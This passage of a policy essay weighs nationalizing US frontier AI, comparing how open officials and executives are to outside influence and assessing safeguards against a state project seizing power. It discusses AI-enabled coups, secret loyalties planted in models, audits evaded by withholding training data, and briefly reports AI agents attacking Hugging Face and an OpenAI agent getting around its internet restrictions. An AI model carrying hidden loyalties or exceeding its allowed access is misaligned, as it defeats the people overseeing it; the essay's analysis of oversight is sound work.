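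The government also has milder ways to punish people. Someone who loses a security clearance loses any job that requires one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Former staff may have to submit their writing for review. In 1980 the Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book he had published without permission, though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

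Cleared staff could still lawfully report concerns to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees. Those channels are useful when an official has broken a rule, but less so when a researcher thinks a lawful decision is reckless, because the people who receive the complaint may agree with the decision and the researcher cannot appeal to the public.

Soft nationalization restricts only the staff who do classified work. Their colleagues can still talk and change employers, which is a good reason to keep the classified part of a company small.

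### Are elected officials safer than executives?

Many people would accept these losses because officials answer to the law and to elections, while companies answer mainly to their owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Forethought's note on world government makes the argument in more detail. It argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could end up running the world, and that companies are badly suited to that. Nobody designed corporate boards to govern political power, whereas democracies have at least been tested at it. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, and even if the board held firm, the largest shareholders would be in charge. The note adds that the state would probably step in anyway, so it would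 be better to plan a government project than to set one up in a panic.

It is a serious argument, but the same note explains why a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government has far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over if it becomes too strong. Nothing inside the country could check a government project in the same way, so nationalizing AI removes that safeguard. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, which is partly why Forethought prefers a project shared by several democracies.

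The law also restrains officials less than the argument assumes. Much of the control that the federal government has gained over AI companies is not based on any specific statute. Members of Congress answer most directly to voters, but they would know less about a secret project than its appointed director.

Elections also make choices reversible. A new president could rewrite a model specification, replace the project's director or sell the project. Trump dropped Biden's reporting order and export rule on model weights within months of taking office. Voters cannot remove the seven co-founders who control Anthropic's general shareholder votes. For ordinary policy, this reversibility is a strong argument for state control.

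A change of president is a weaker safeguard against lock-in for powers that every new president wants to keep. No president has given up authority over nuclear weapons, and a successor who inherited a superintelligent AI that obeyed the White House might be just as reluctant to give it up. A new president also can't recall published weights or reverse a war, and might not be able to find a loyalty that someone had hidden in a model several generations earlier.

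The argument fails completely if the people who hold the project can prevent the next transfer of power, which they might be able to do without robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the early steps would look like an unusually successful presidency. A head of state with sole access to superhuman political advice wins landslide elections with carefully targeted messages. He prosecutes his opponents selectively, then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, too few people are able or willing to stop him.

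Public opinion might not stop such a leader either. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. Even in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project, 31% did.

Who decides would also depend on timing. The next presidential election is in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. If AI started improving itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, whoever was in office would make the lasting decisions, and voters could judge them only afterwards.

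Keeping AI private would not remove the risk of a coup, because company leaders could stage one too. A company that automated its own research and then much of the economy could own enough factories and robots to build an army quickly. In a scenario from Forethought, a chief executive does this when the government tries to break up his company. Executives could also gain exclusive access to frontier AI more easily than officials, and few people inside their companies can overrule them.

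But a company executive has to hide his power grab until it is too late to stop him, and he has no lawful claim to command anyone's soldiers. A president can seize power mostly in the open, with a legal justification for each step. Mature democracies have been fairly resistant to military coups, but less so to leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, as Davidson says happened recently in Hungary. He sees considerations on both sides and doesn't say firmly which kind of coup is more likely.

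A state-run project would therefore reduce the danger from chief executives and increase the danger from presidents and project directors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the other checks on the president are working at the time. A crisis serious enough to justify a takeover is also when Congress, the courts and the public are most likely to defer to the president.

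## Are national security officials more or less open to influence than company leaders?

A state-run project would give many lasting decisions about AI to a president and the national security officials around him. Researchers, advocacy groups, ordinary citizens and other outsiders would then have to influence these officials instead of company leaders, whom they try to influence now. To succeed, they must reach the person who decides and change that person's view. That person must have the power to act on the new view, and the decision must last after he or she leaves. Failure on any of these four conditions can cancel success on the rest.

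Company leaders are probably easier to reach and persuade, at least for people who work on AI. Officials can do more once persuaded. Neither group is clearly better at making its decisions last. The evidence for these judgments is indirect. Researchers have run good experiments on who gets to see officials and what changes officials' minds, but none of the experiments below studied the heads of AI companies or security officials making decisions about AI.

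### Reaching the person who decides

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran with an advocacy group. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the rest.

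That is a fivefold difference, though it comes from only eight offices in one group and three in the other. The result applies less directly to security officials, who don't run for office and have less reason to care about donations, although the president who appoints them does care. Officials probably give the most time to people who are useful to them, such as contractors, former colleagues and experts with clearances.

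Secrecy also makes security officials harder to reach than members of Congress. Outsiders often can't find out who is making a decision, or even that one is being made. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects that when people outside government go to the White House to discuss the risks of a new model, they will find everyone in the Situation Room. He notes that the government already plans to classify which models it designates as frontier models.

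Some outsiders still gain influence. Leicht says that small banks worried about hacking drew Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, into AI policy. Bessent is now a member of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The banks had an advantage over most AI safety researchers because a cabinet department's job includes looking after them.

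Company leaders are more accessible to people in their own field than national security officials are. They need to recruit researchers, so they have to care what researchers think of them, and many answer critics in public. When critics accused Anthropic in November of planning to hand power over to AI, Amodei replied at length on Twitter, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #196*. A director of national intelligence would probably not reply that way to critics of a classified programme.

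The leaders of AI companies have no duty to listen to outsiders. A nurse in Ohio has two senators and a representative whose offices will at least read her letter, and she can vote against them, but she has no such claim on Sam Altman. Even a secretive government might do better than a company at giving everyone a fair chance to be heard, though companies are better today at giving people with relevant knowledge a hearing.

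### Changing their view

The best evidence that research can change what officials do comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. In the second, researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a short session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Learning about the research made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, an increase of about a third.

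That is a large effect for one short session. But reminder letters cost almost nothing, bring in money and make few enemies. Slowing down AI is expensive, officials who fear China see it as dangerous, and no trial has shown that it works. The Brazilian result suggests that officials will act on clear evidence when the action is easy, which is a much weaker claim than saying researchers could persuade a president to pause AI.

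For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers and other people attending workshops on development aid to guess how well a programme worked, showed them new results, and asked them to guess again. Participants changed their guesses more when the results were better than they had expected than when the results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

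If security officials think the same way, they would overreact to a report that a new model was performing well and underreact to a report that it had failed a safety test. They might also treat one small test as conclusive. There is no reason to think executives are immune to these errors, and they also have a financial stake in good news.

Another difficulty in influencing security officials is that they see intelligence that outsiders cannot. A researcher who argues that China is not racing to superintelligence cannot rebut a classified report to the contrary. Officials may not need to reply, since they can assume the researcher would agree if he had read the report.

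Officials may be easier to persuade than executives about some dangers, though, such as theft, hacking and biological weapons, because they already guard against them. In Leicht's account, the real decision-makers are alarmed by what the models mean for security and have little patience with the tech industry's subtler arguments. They would act reluctantly, adding restrictions one danger at a time. So it is probably fairly easy to alarm a security official about AI, but much harder to steer what he does next. Someone who warns that a model is dangerous, hoping to slow development, may see the government classify the model and keep building.

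Amodei's change of mind shows what can move a company leader. People first called for a pause in 2023, and he still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says he changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Three years of argument from outsiders seem to have mattered less to him than the events of one summer. Outsiders did help him understand those events, since his essay links to METR's investigation when it describes how the agents behaved.

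Amodei also describes an easier way to influence rival companies. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates who want to fit in might overstate how much they care. The only evidence for this is Amodei's word, but it is plausible because frontier developers compete for a small number of people. The Pentagon also has to recruit, but a state-run project with no American rivals would face much less of this pressure.

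### The power to act

A company leader can rewrite a model specification or cancel a release without asking anyone outside the company, but cannot slow the whole industry that way. By late July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building frontier AI increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

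Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from pausing together. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. He wants officials to help the companies talk to each other and to give them limited antitrust exemptions for safety work (NDTV Profit, *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*).

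A president has more power than any of these executives, and would have much more in a state-run project, but the officials around him aren't necessarily powerful. David Sacks, who was one of the most influential people in the White House on AI, fought the first version of this year's executive order on early access to new models. According to Leicht, he won only a small delay and a shorter review period. An outsider who had completely persuaded Sacks would have gained very little.

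The law professor Michael Glennon makes a broader version of this point in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He asks why President Obama, who had campaigned against much of President Bush's security policy, kept so much of it, including mass surveillance and drone strikes. He argues that the United States has a second set of institutions behind the presidency, Congress and the courts that the public sees. Several hundred senior people in the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most security policy, and they stay when presidents leave. Glennon attributes their influence to knowing more than elected leaders and controlling what reaches the president's desk, not to a plot. He adds that they have good reason to exaggerate threats, because officials are blamed harshly for missing one.

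If Glennon is right, persuading a president may not be enough. Outsiders would also have to persuade a few hundred people whose names they mostly don't know. But anyone who did persuade those people could expect the policy to survive an election.

The continuity that Glennon describes has other explanations. Voters and Congress wanted much of the same policy, and it was Congress, for example, that stopped Obama from moving prisoners from Guantanamo Bay to the United States. AI policy has also swung sharply between presidents so far, which would be surprising if a permanent bureaucracy were running it. But in at least one small sign of the resistance he describes, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos while the Pentagon was still defending its action against Anthropic in court. Glennon's argument would probably apply to AI much more strongly after a takeover, when the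 work would move into the agencies he wrote about.

### Whether the choice lasts

Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging case for outsiders. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, traced its history in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists at places such as Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the military, developed the idea that two enemies could make war less likely by limiting certain weapons together. Some of them then joined or advised the Kennedy administration, including Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser. They also explained the idea to Soviet scientists at private conferences.

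Soviet leaders took years to accept the American argument against missile defences. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that building defences against missiles would only make the other side build more missiles. Kosygin thought this was absurd, but five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

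This group did well on all four parts. It had friends in government, a new argument, a president with the power to negotiate and a treaty that outlasted everyone's term in office. The scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb a decade earlier had formal access and still lost, partly because they proposed giving up a weapon rather than managing one, as the arms controllers did. Adler chose to study an idea that succeeded, so his case can't show how often such ideas succeed. The success was also limited, since both countries kept adding nuclear warheads to their long-range missiles through the 1970s.

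A more recent attempt at influence succeeded at first but did not last. In December 2023 Politico's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* reported that RAND had helped write Biden's reporting order. RAND's experts had persuaded the right people and the president had acted, but Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

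Company promises don't reliably last longer than government decisions, or the reverse. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The promise still lasted more than five times as long as Biden's executive order on AI. How long a decision lasts seems to depend more on its form than on who makes it. Treaties and statutes are hard to undo, unlike executive orders and company principles. An outsider who wants a lasting result therefore probably needs Congress, whoever owns the companies.

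State ownership could make some decisions permanent, since no president would have much reason to give up a model trained to obey the White House. But officials would make those decisions, so outsiders would gain from their permanence only if they had influenced the officials beforehand.

### One request and several answers

In 2026, people asked both company leaders and officials to pace the development of frontier AI. The requests were nearly the same, so they offer the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two groups, though a very imperfect one.

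In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Amodei and two of his co-founders and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, made a single modest request. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

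On September 4, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI, which they called the strongest in the country, published a letter, hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), asking the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. Company employees had earlier appealed to the government, so each group seems to have doubted that the institution it knew best would act.

Amodei's September essay turned the request into a plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days.

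Trump refused just as fast. Two days after the essay appeared, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to his belief that AI leadership is central to the contest with China. She adds that he and his allies see the executives' fears as exaggerated or self-serving.

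He did move a little afterwards, with the voluntary accord and then the Super Intelligence Force. It isn't clear whether the calls for a slower pace influenced either. Jay Clayton, who leads the force, is the security official whose answer would matter most, but he has no evident mandate to slow anything. According to Mint, his job is to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", meaning threats from superintelligence, and none of the deadlines his force agreed with the companies in December concerns pace.

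In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump opposed regulation.

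The November elections improved the odds of AI legislation. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told a reporter that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). But none of this has produced a law yet, and Democrats haven't agreed on whether to set up a special committee, let alone what a bill should contain.

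| Who | Answer to the request | What they had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the request | Promised access for outside evaluators and delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and later proposed limits on superintelligence | Paused some training after safety incidents, then released new models |
| Google | Voiced support for a coordinated slowdown | Released a new frontier model and joined the accord |
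| SpaceX | Musk agreed | Joined the accord |
| Trump | Refused | Hosted the accord and created the task force |
| Clayton | No clear answer | Set deadlines for audits, but not for pace |
| Congress | Divided | Drafted bills and passed none |
| State legislators | Wanted the companies to go further | Had already passed safety laws |

Company leaders appeared more open to influence than officials, but there are several reasons to doubt that they were. The first is that an executive who supports a slowdown that binds everyone gives up nothing until somebody imposes it. In November, while its leaders were still calling for restraint, OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Google released Gemini Neon the same month.

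OpenAI's real pauses are poor evidence that its leaders are open to influence, too. It stopped some training for two weeks in August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, and suspended more work in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI was reacting to its own accidents and would probably have had to stop even if no outsider had asked.

Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence because it requires a real sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But smaller research projects continue, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out, and Anthropic can afford to wait because it had raised $81.3 billion from investors 11 days before the announcement.

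Amodei also stands to gain from the plan. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and asking for a slowdown that could preserve its position. Karpf grants that the concern may be sincere. But the plan came from inside the industry, so it shows that company leaders can persuade each other and is much weaker evidence that outsiders can persuade them.

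The result was nearly the opposite for a harder request, a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar support. Amodei rejects stopping development as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Some elected officials were more open on this question than any leading executive, probably because they had nothing to lose by agreeing and many voters agreed. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

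Trump's refusal also shows only how one president answered one request in September 2026. Another president might have accepted it, and Trump might accept it after a worse accident. None of the officials who gave a clear answer was a career security official, so the year's events are almost no evidence about the people Glennon had in mind. But under a state-run project, the president's answer would have settled the matter. The six-week delay happened because someone else could decide too.

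### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers helps to show which of the four parts matters most. Suppose five companies are equally placed, so each has a one in five chance of being the one whose choice lasts. Outsiders reach each company's leader 30% of the time. When they do, they change the leader's mind 20% of the time, the leader is free to act, and the choice lasts half the time.

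For one company, the chance that outsiders change a lasting decision is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6%. Across all five companies, it is 3%. Suppose one state official decides instead, and is just as easy to persuade, just as free to act and just as good at making a choice last. Outsiders do equally well if they can reach that official 30% of the time.

If one official took over decisions from the leaders of five companies, each leader would have mattered only a fifth as much as the official, but outsiders would have had five people to try to persuade. Merging the companies therefore doesn't by itself make the decision easier or harder to influence. It does make the result riskier, because outsiders who fail to persuade the official have nobody else to try.

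The break-even point changes a lot when persuasion or durability differs. Each cell in the table shows how often outsiders would have to reach the official to have as much influence as they had with the five companies.

| | State choices last half as long as company choices | Equally long | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official half as easy to persuade as a company leader** | Impossible (120%) | 60% | 30% |
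| **Equally easy** | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| **Twice as easy** | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |

"Half as long" means that a choice is half as likely to last. For someone who wants AI to go more slowly, the top row seems about right under the current administration, and the middle column is a reasonable guess about durability. That person would need to reach the official 60% of the time. In Kalla and Broockman's study, donors got a senior meeting 12.5% of the time, even though the politicians wanted their money. A defence contractor might well manage 60%, but a safety researcher without a clearance almost certainly wouldn't.

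The 30% figure for companies is also too high for some outsiders. It might be fair for a well-known researcher, but for the nurse in Ohio the chance is close to zero, so even a small chance of reaching an official would be an improvement.

The calculation assumes that outsiders can approach all five companies. A small group that can afford only one campaign would have a 0.6% chance of changing a lasting decision if it approached one company. It would have the same chance with the state if it could reach the official 6% of the time. A single decision-maker therefore suits small, poorly funded groups better than large ones, provided they can identify that person.

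Some decisions, such as a pause, work only if every leading company joins. In the example, outsiders have a 6% chance of convincing each leader, so if the leaders decided independently, the chance of convincing all five would be less than one in a million. The real chance is much higher because executives copy each other, as Altman and Musk showed in September, but it is still probably lower than the chance of convincing one official who can order all five companies to stop.

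Warning the public about a danger, by contrast, takes only one company. The chance that at least one of five leaders agrees is about 27%, while outsiders would have only a 20% chance of persuading the official even if they were certain to meet him. People who care mostly about a coordinated pause therefore have some reason to prefer a single decision-maker, while those who care mostly about openness and dissent have good reason to prefer several. But having several companies also makes some harmful acts more likely, because one careless company is enough to publish dangerous weights.

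### Everyone else gets the same openings

The example has only one group of outsiders. In practice, whatever makes an official easy to influence also helps rivals, lobbyists and foreign governments. Suppose people who want caution reach the official 30% of the time, while an equally persuasive lobby that wants speed reaches him 60% of the time. Caution then loses ground on average, and a more open official would make this worse if the lobby gained more of the extra access. Any group's prospects therefore depend on whether it can reach the official more easily than its opponents can.

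Company leaders are themselves among the best lobbyists. Nvidia's Jensen Huang built a close relationship with Trump, and in December 2025, after months of his lobbying, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in late November it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. Amodei, by contrast, was publicly insulted by Trump in response to his essay. Under state control, access would depend heavily on which executives, donors and former officials the president liked at the time.

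Foreign governments try to influence both company leaders and national security officials. American intelligence officials concluded that the former Megaspeed executive involved with Huang was a Chinese asset. Companies have less protection against this than the government, which vets its staff, watches for spies and can prosecute them. But a foreign leader can ask a president for things openly at a summit, without using a spy. If a single office in Washington decided who could use American AI and how fast it advanced, every foreign ministry would have a reason to try to influence that office, and most of them have far more practice at influencing officials than AI researchers do.

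## What rules could stop a state-run project from deciding for everyone?

A safeguard on a state-run project has to constrain the people who run it. Someone needs the power to use it, some event has to trigger it, and it has to hold up when a president or director wants to fire that person, rewrite the rule or ignore it. The published proposals meet the first two requirements fairly well but are much weaker on the third.

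### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AGI development, but assumes it has done so and asks how to make the project less dangerous. She announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, stay able to give up the race if nobody can control it safely, and plan from the start for the world after AGI. Her seven safety features serve those priorities. The last column of the table goes beyond her paper, which does not cover the concentration of power.

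| Feature | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and dissent | Technical staff, who report to the board and the White House | A regular date, a jump in computing power, or a listed dangerous capability | Set the thresholds high, or punish the first person who reports |
| Pauses | Any technical employee at first, then the board | Signs of extreme risk, or a missing safety case | Discourage people from using them |
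| Board | Civilian technical experts | Training at a new scale, or a new internal use of a model | Fire the members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general and a separate risk team | Each stage of a model's development | Fire the inspector, or restrict access |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | An office separate from the builders | Chinese progress, stolen weights, a threat of war or an internal coup | Ask for more alarming estimates |
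| Research on verifying treaties | A national laboratory | None, since it runs from the start | Cut its budget |
| Limits on automated research | Safety teams and the board | AI speeds up research beyond a set limit | Raise the limit and cite China |

Under the pause rule, even a junior researcher who thought a model was trying to escape could stop the training run through one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't talk him out of it. A halt of more than about an hour would need approval from someone more senior, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. But Toyota's managers want to find faults, while a project director who is racing China might see a stopped run mainly as lost time. The rule would also be weaker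 if AI systems took over most of the research, because few people would be left to call a halt.

The board would also have to approve each new stage by a supermajority, after the technical teams presented a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that the project would probably have to pause. That conclusion is sensible, but a pause would give an impatient president a reason to get rid of the board.

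### Can the president fire the board?

Hastings-Woodhouse models her proposed AGI board partly on the one that oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints the nuclear board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The Energy Department may reject that board's recommendations, but she wants Congress to make the AGI board's decisions binding.

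Nine months after she wrote, the Supreme Court made such a board much easier for the president to control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held that Congress cannot stop the president from firing at will the members of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains. A board that can forbid a government project to train a model probably exercises executive power, which would let the president fire its members. An advisory board might keep some protection, but the project could ignore its advice.

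On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). An AGI board could argue that it needs a similar exception, but it would lack the Federal Reserve's history of more than a century.

Careful drafting could make it harder for a president to escape oversight by firing the board. Suppose the law barred the project from training a larger model without the votes of four Senate-confirmed board members. A president who fired the board would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements before the project could train a larger model. He could still ignore the law, but he would have to do so openly.

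The other watchdogs are just as exposed. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees, including some who say their managers punished them for reporting wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss members of that board too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The board then went months without enough members to decide cases.

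### A coup-proof plan

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups takes up the problem that Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside. It recommends avoiding a single project unless centralization is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, the paper asks for four things:

- as little centralization as possible, with a public-private partnership preferred to nationalization and several organizations selling access to the models;
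- oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries;
- formal rules on how people may use the AI;
- checks between senior officials, so that no one person can decide too much.

The fourth item might mean that the legislature has to approve both the appointment and the removal of the project's leaders. In the United States, the Senate can refuse to confirm a director, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1926 that Congress cannot require the Senate's consent before a president removes an executive official. This is a reason to take the preference for a partnership seriously, because a company's managers aren't federal officers and the president couldn't simply dismiss them, though he could threaten the company's contracts.

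Some checks are technical. To make it harder to plant a secret loyalty, one team would write the model specification, another would turn it into training data and a third would train the model. Several people would review all the code. The project would also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and keep copies in several places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model. A director could defeat the first two checks by filling every team with loyal people, or with AI systems. The fingerprint is harder to fake, but it shows only that the model hasn't changed since training, and someone might have planted the loyalty before then.

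Outside auditors would look for what the fingerprint misses. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model. Teams that could see the training data found the objective, but a team that could only talk to the model did not. A director who wanted an audit to fail might therefore only need to deny the auditors the training data on security grounds.

### Models that refuse, and several suppliers

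Armies have sometimes stopped coups by disobeying. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, where some commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants, someone has to build the same capacity to refuse into those systems.

The basic rule is that a model deployed in government should follow the law and refuse orders to break it. For autonomous weapons, Forethought considers further limits. Each officer might command only a small group of machines, or using a large group might require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Only human soldiers might be allowed to respond to a human uprising at home. Each weapon might also have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

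The simplest way round these rules is to use a copy of the model trained without them. Developers often make such copies for research, so the paper suggests logging every use, requiring several people's approval, or not making the copies at all. A president could also have Justice Department lawyers declare an order lawful, and their opinions generally bind the rest of the executive branch. And he could do much of the damage lawfully, one step at a time. A model's refusal to obey is therefore a much better defence against robots surrounding a parliament than against a slow weakening of the checks on a president.

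Using several suppliers protects against a flaw or loyalty in any one of them. Forethought wants armed forces to buy autonomous systems from several providers whose designs rely on AI from different projects. The second condition is harder to meet. If three contractors all used the national project's model, their drones could all share the same hidden loyalty. If all AI projects merged into one, this safeguard would be impossible.

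A president could also narrow the choice of suppliers. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic stands, officials could lawfully keep only suppliers whose models never refuse.

### A project that does less

In its note on a single Western AI project, Forethought suggests limiting the project to pre-training and safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. In a fuller version of the idea, more than five companies would adapt and sell the models, the law would ban the project from doing so, and outsiders would watch the project closely. American companies would no longer race to train ever larger models, and customers could still change suppliers.

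The project would still keep some of the most dangerous parts. It would train AI systems to do research for its own use, and those could give its insiders a large lead over the companies. A loyalty hidden in the base model might also survive adaptation and end up in every company's products. The companies could complain if the project stopped sharing, but officials could call the delay a security measure, and a company that complained loudly might worry about having to wait longer for the next model.

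Forethought also mentions limits on the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Federal agencies already follow similar rules. They generally have to give their income to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it, and Congress regularly forbids them to spend money on propaganda. Applying the Treasury rule to the project would matter most, because a project that could cover its costs from sales would not need Congress to fund it.

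Even if the project bought no advertisements, a president could ask its best model how to win the next election. The coups paper therefore recommends a separate rule against using government AI for the gain of a person or party. A new rule would be needed because the Hatch Act, which limits campaigning by federal employees, exempts the president. Enforcing the new rule would require someone outside the White House to keep records of what the president's staff asked the model.

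### Spreading the security powers

Leicht expects the security agencies to take control of much of AI policy and thinks arguments against that will mostly fail, so he would rather divide the new powers three ways.

The first division of power is inside the executive branch, between intelligence and civilian agencies. The June executive order made the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models the order covers. Once information about a model is secret, the agencies that hold it can claim that only they are qualified to make the next decision, which tends to lead to more secrecy. Keeping civilian bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation involved would leave Congress a part of the process that it could see and correct. But the president controls both kinds of agency and could end this arrangement with one order.

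The second division is between the president and Congress. Leicht supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that gives outside evaluators a formal role. He would rather pass an imperfect law soon than wait for a better one. Laws written during a crisis often give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did after the September 11 attacks. As of early December, Congress had not passed the bill.

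The third division gives some authority to people outside government. Independent evaluators would test models, and an investigator would look into AI incidents. The investigator would resemble the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about plane crashes but cannot regulate airlines. If evaluators became better at testing models than the National Security Agency, officials would find it hard to argue that the agency should do this work. This case for outside evaluators is stronger while developers are private, because a state-run project could refuse to give them clearances. Leicht admits that none of his ideas is "government-proof", but he thinks many officials don't want responsibility for AI and would accept a workable alternative.

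Forethought has more specific ideas for what Congress could do about government use of AI. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a special court, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would inspect AI used in national security work. These measures would be useful because AI leaves far more of a record than a roomful of officials does. An agency could still move sensitive work to a system that doesn't keep logs, so the penalty for missing records would matter as much as the requirement to keep them.

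The annual defence bill is the natural place for such rules, since Congress passes one every year. Last year's bill widened congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. The drafts for fiscal 2027 cover autonomous weapons policy and AI procurement, according to LawAI, a group that studies the law of AI. A statute would be an improvement because the main rules on autonomous weapons are now in a Pentagon directive, which the department could withdraw at any time.

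### Rules that the people in charge can revoke

Forethought doubts that rules can replace competition, and that doubt applies to nearly everything above. Checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so whoever ran the project could drop them once it had huge power.

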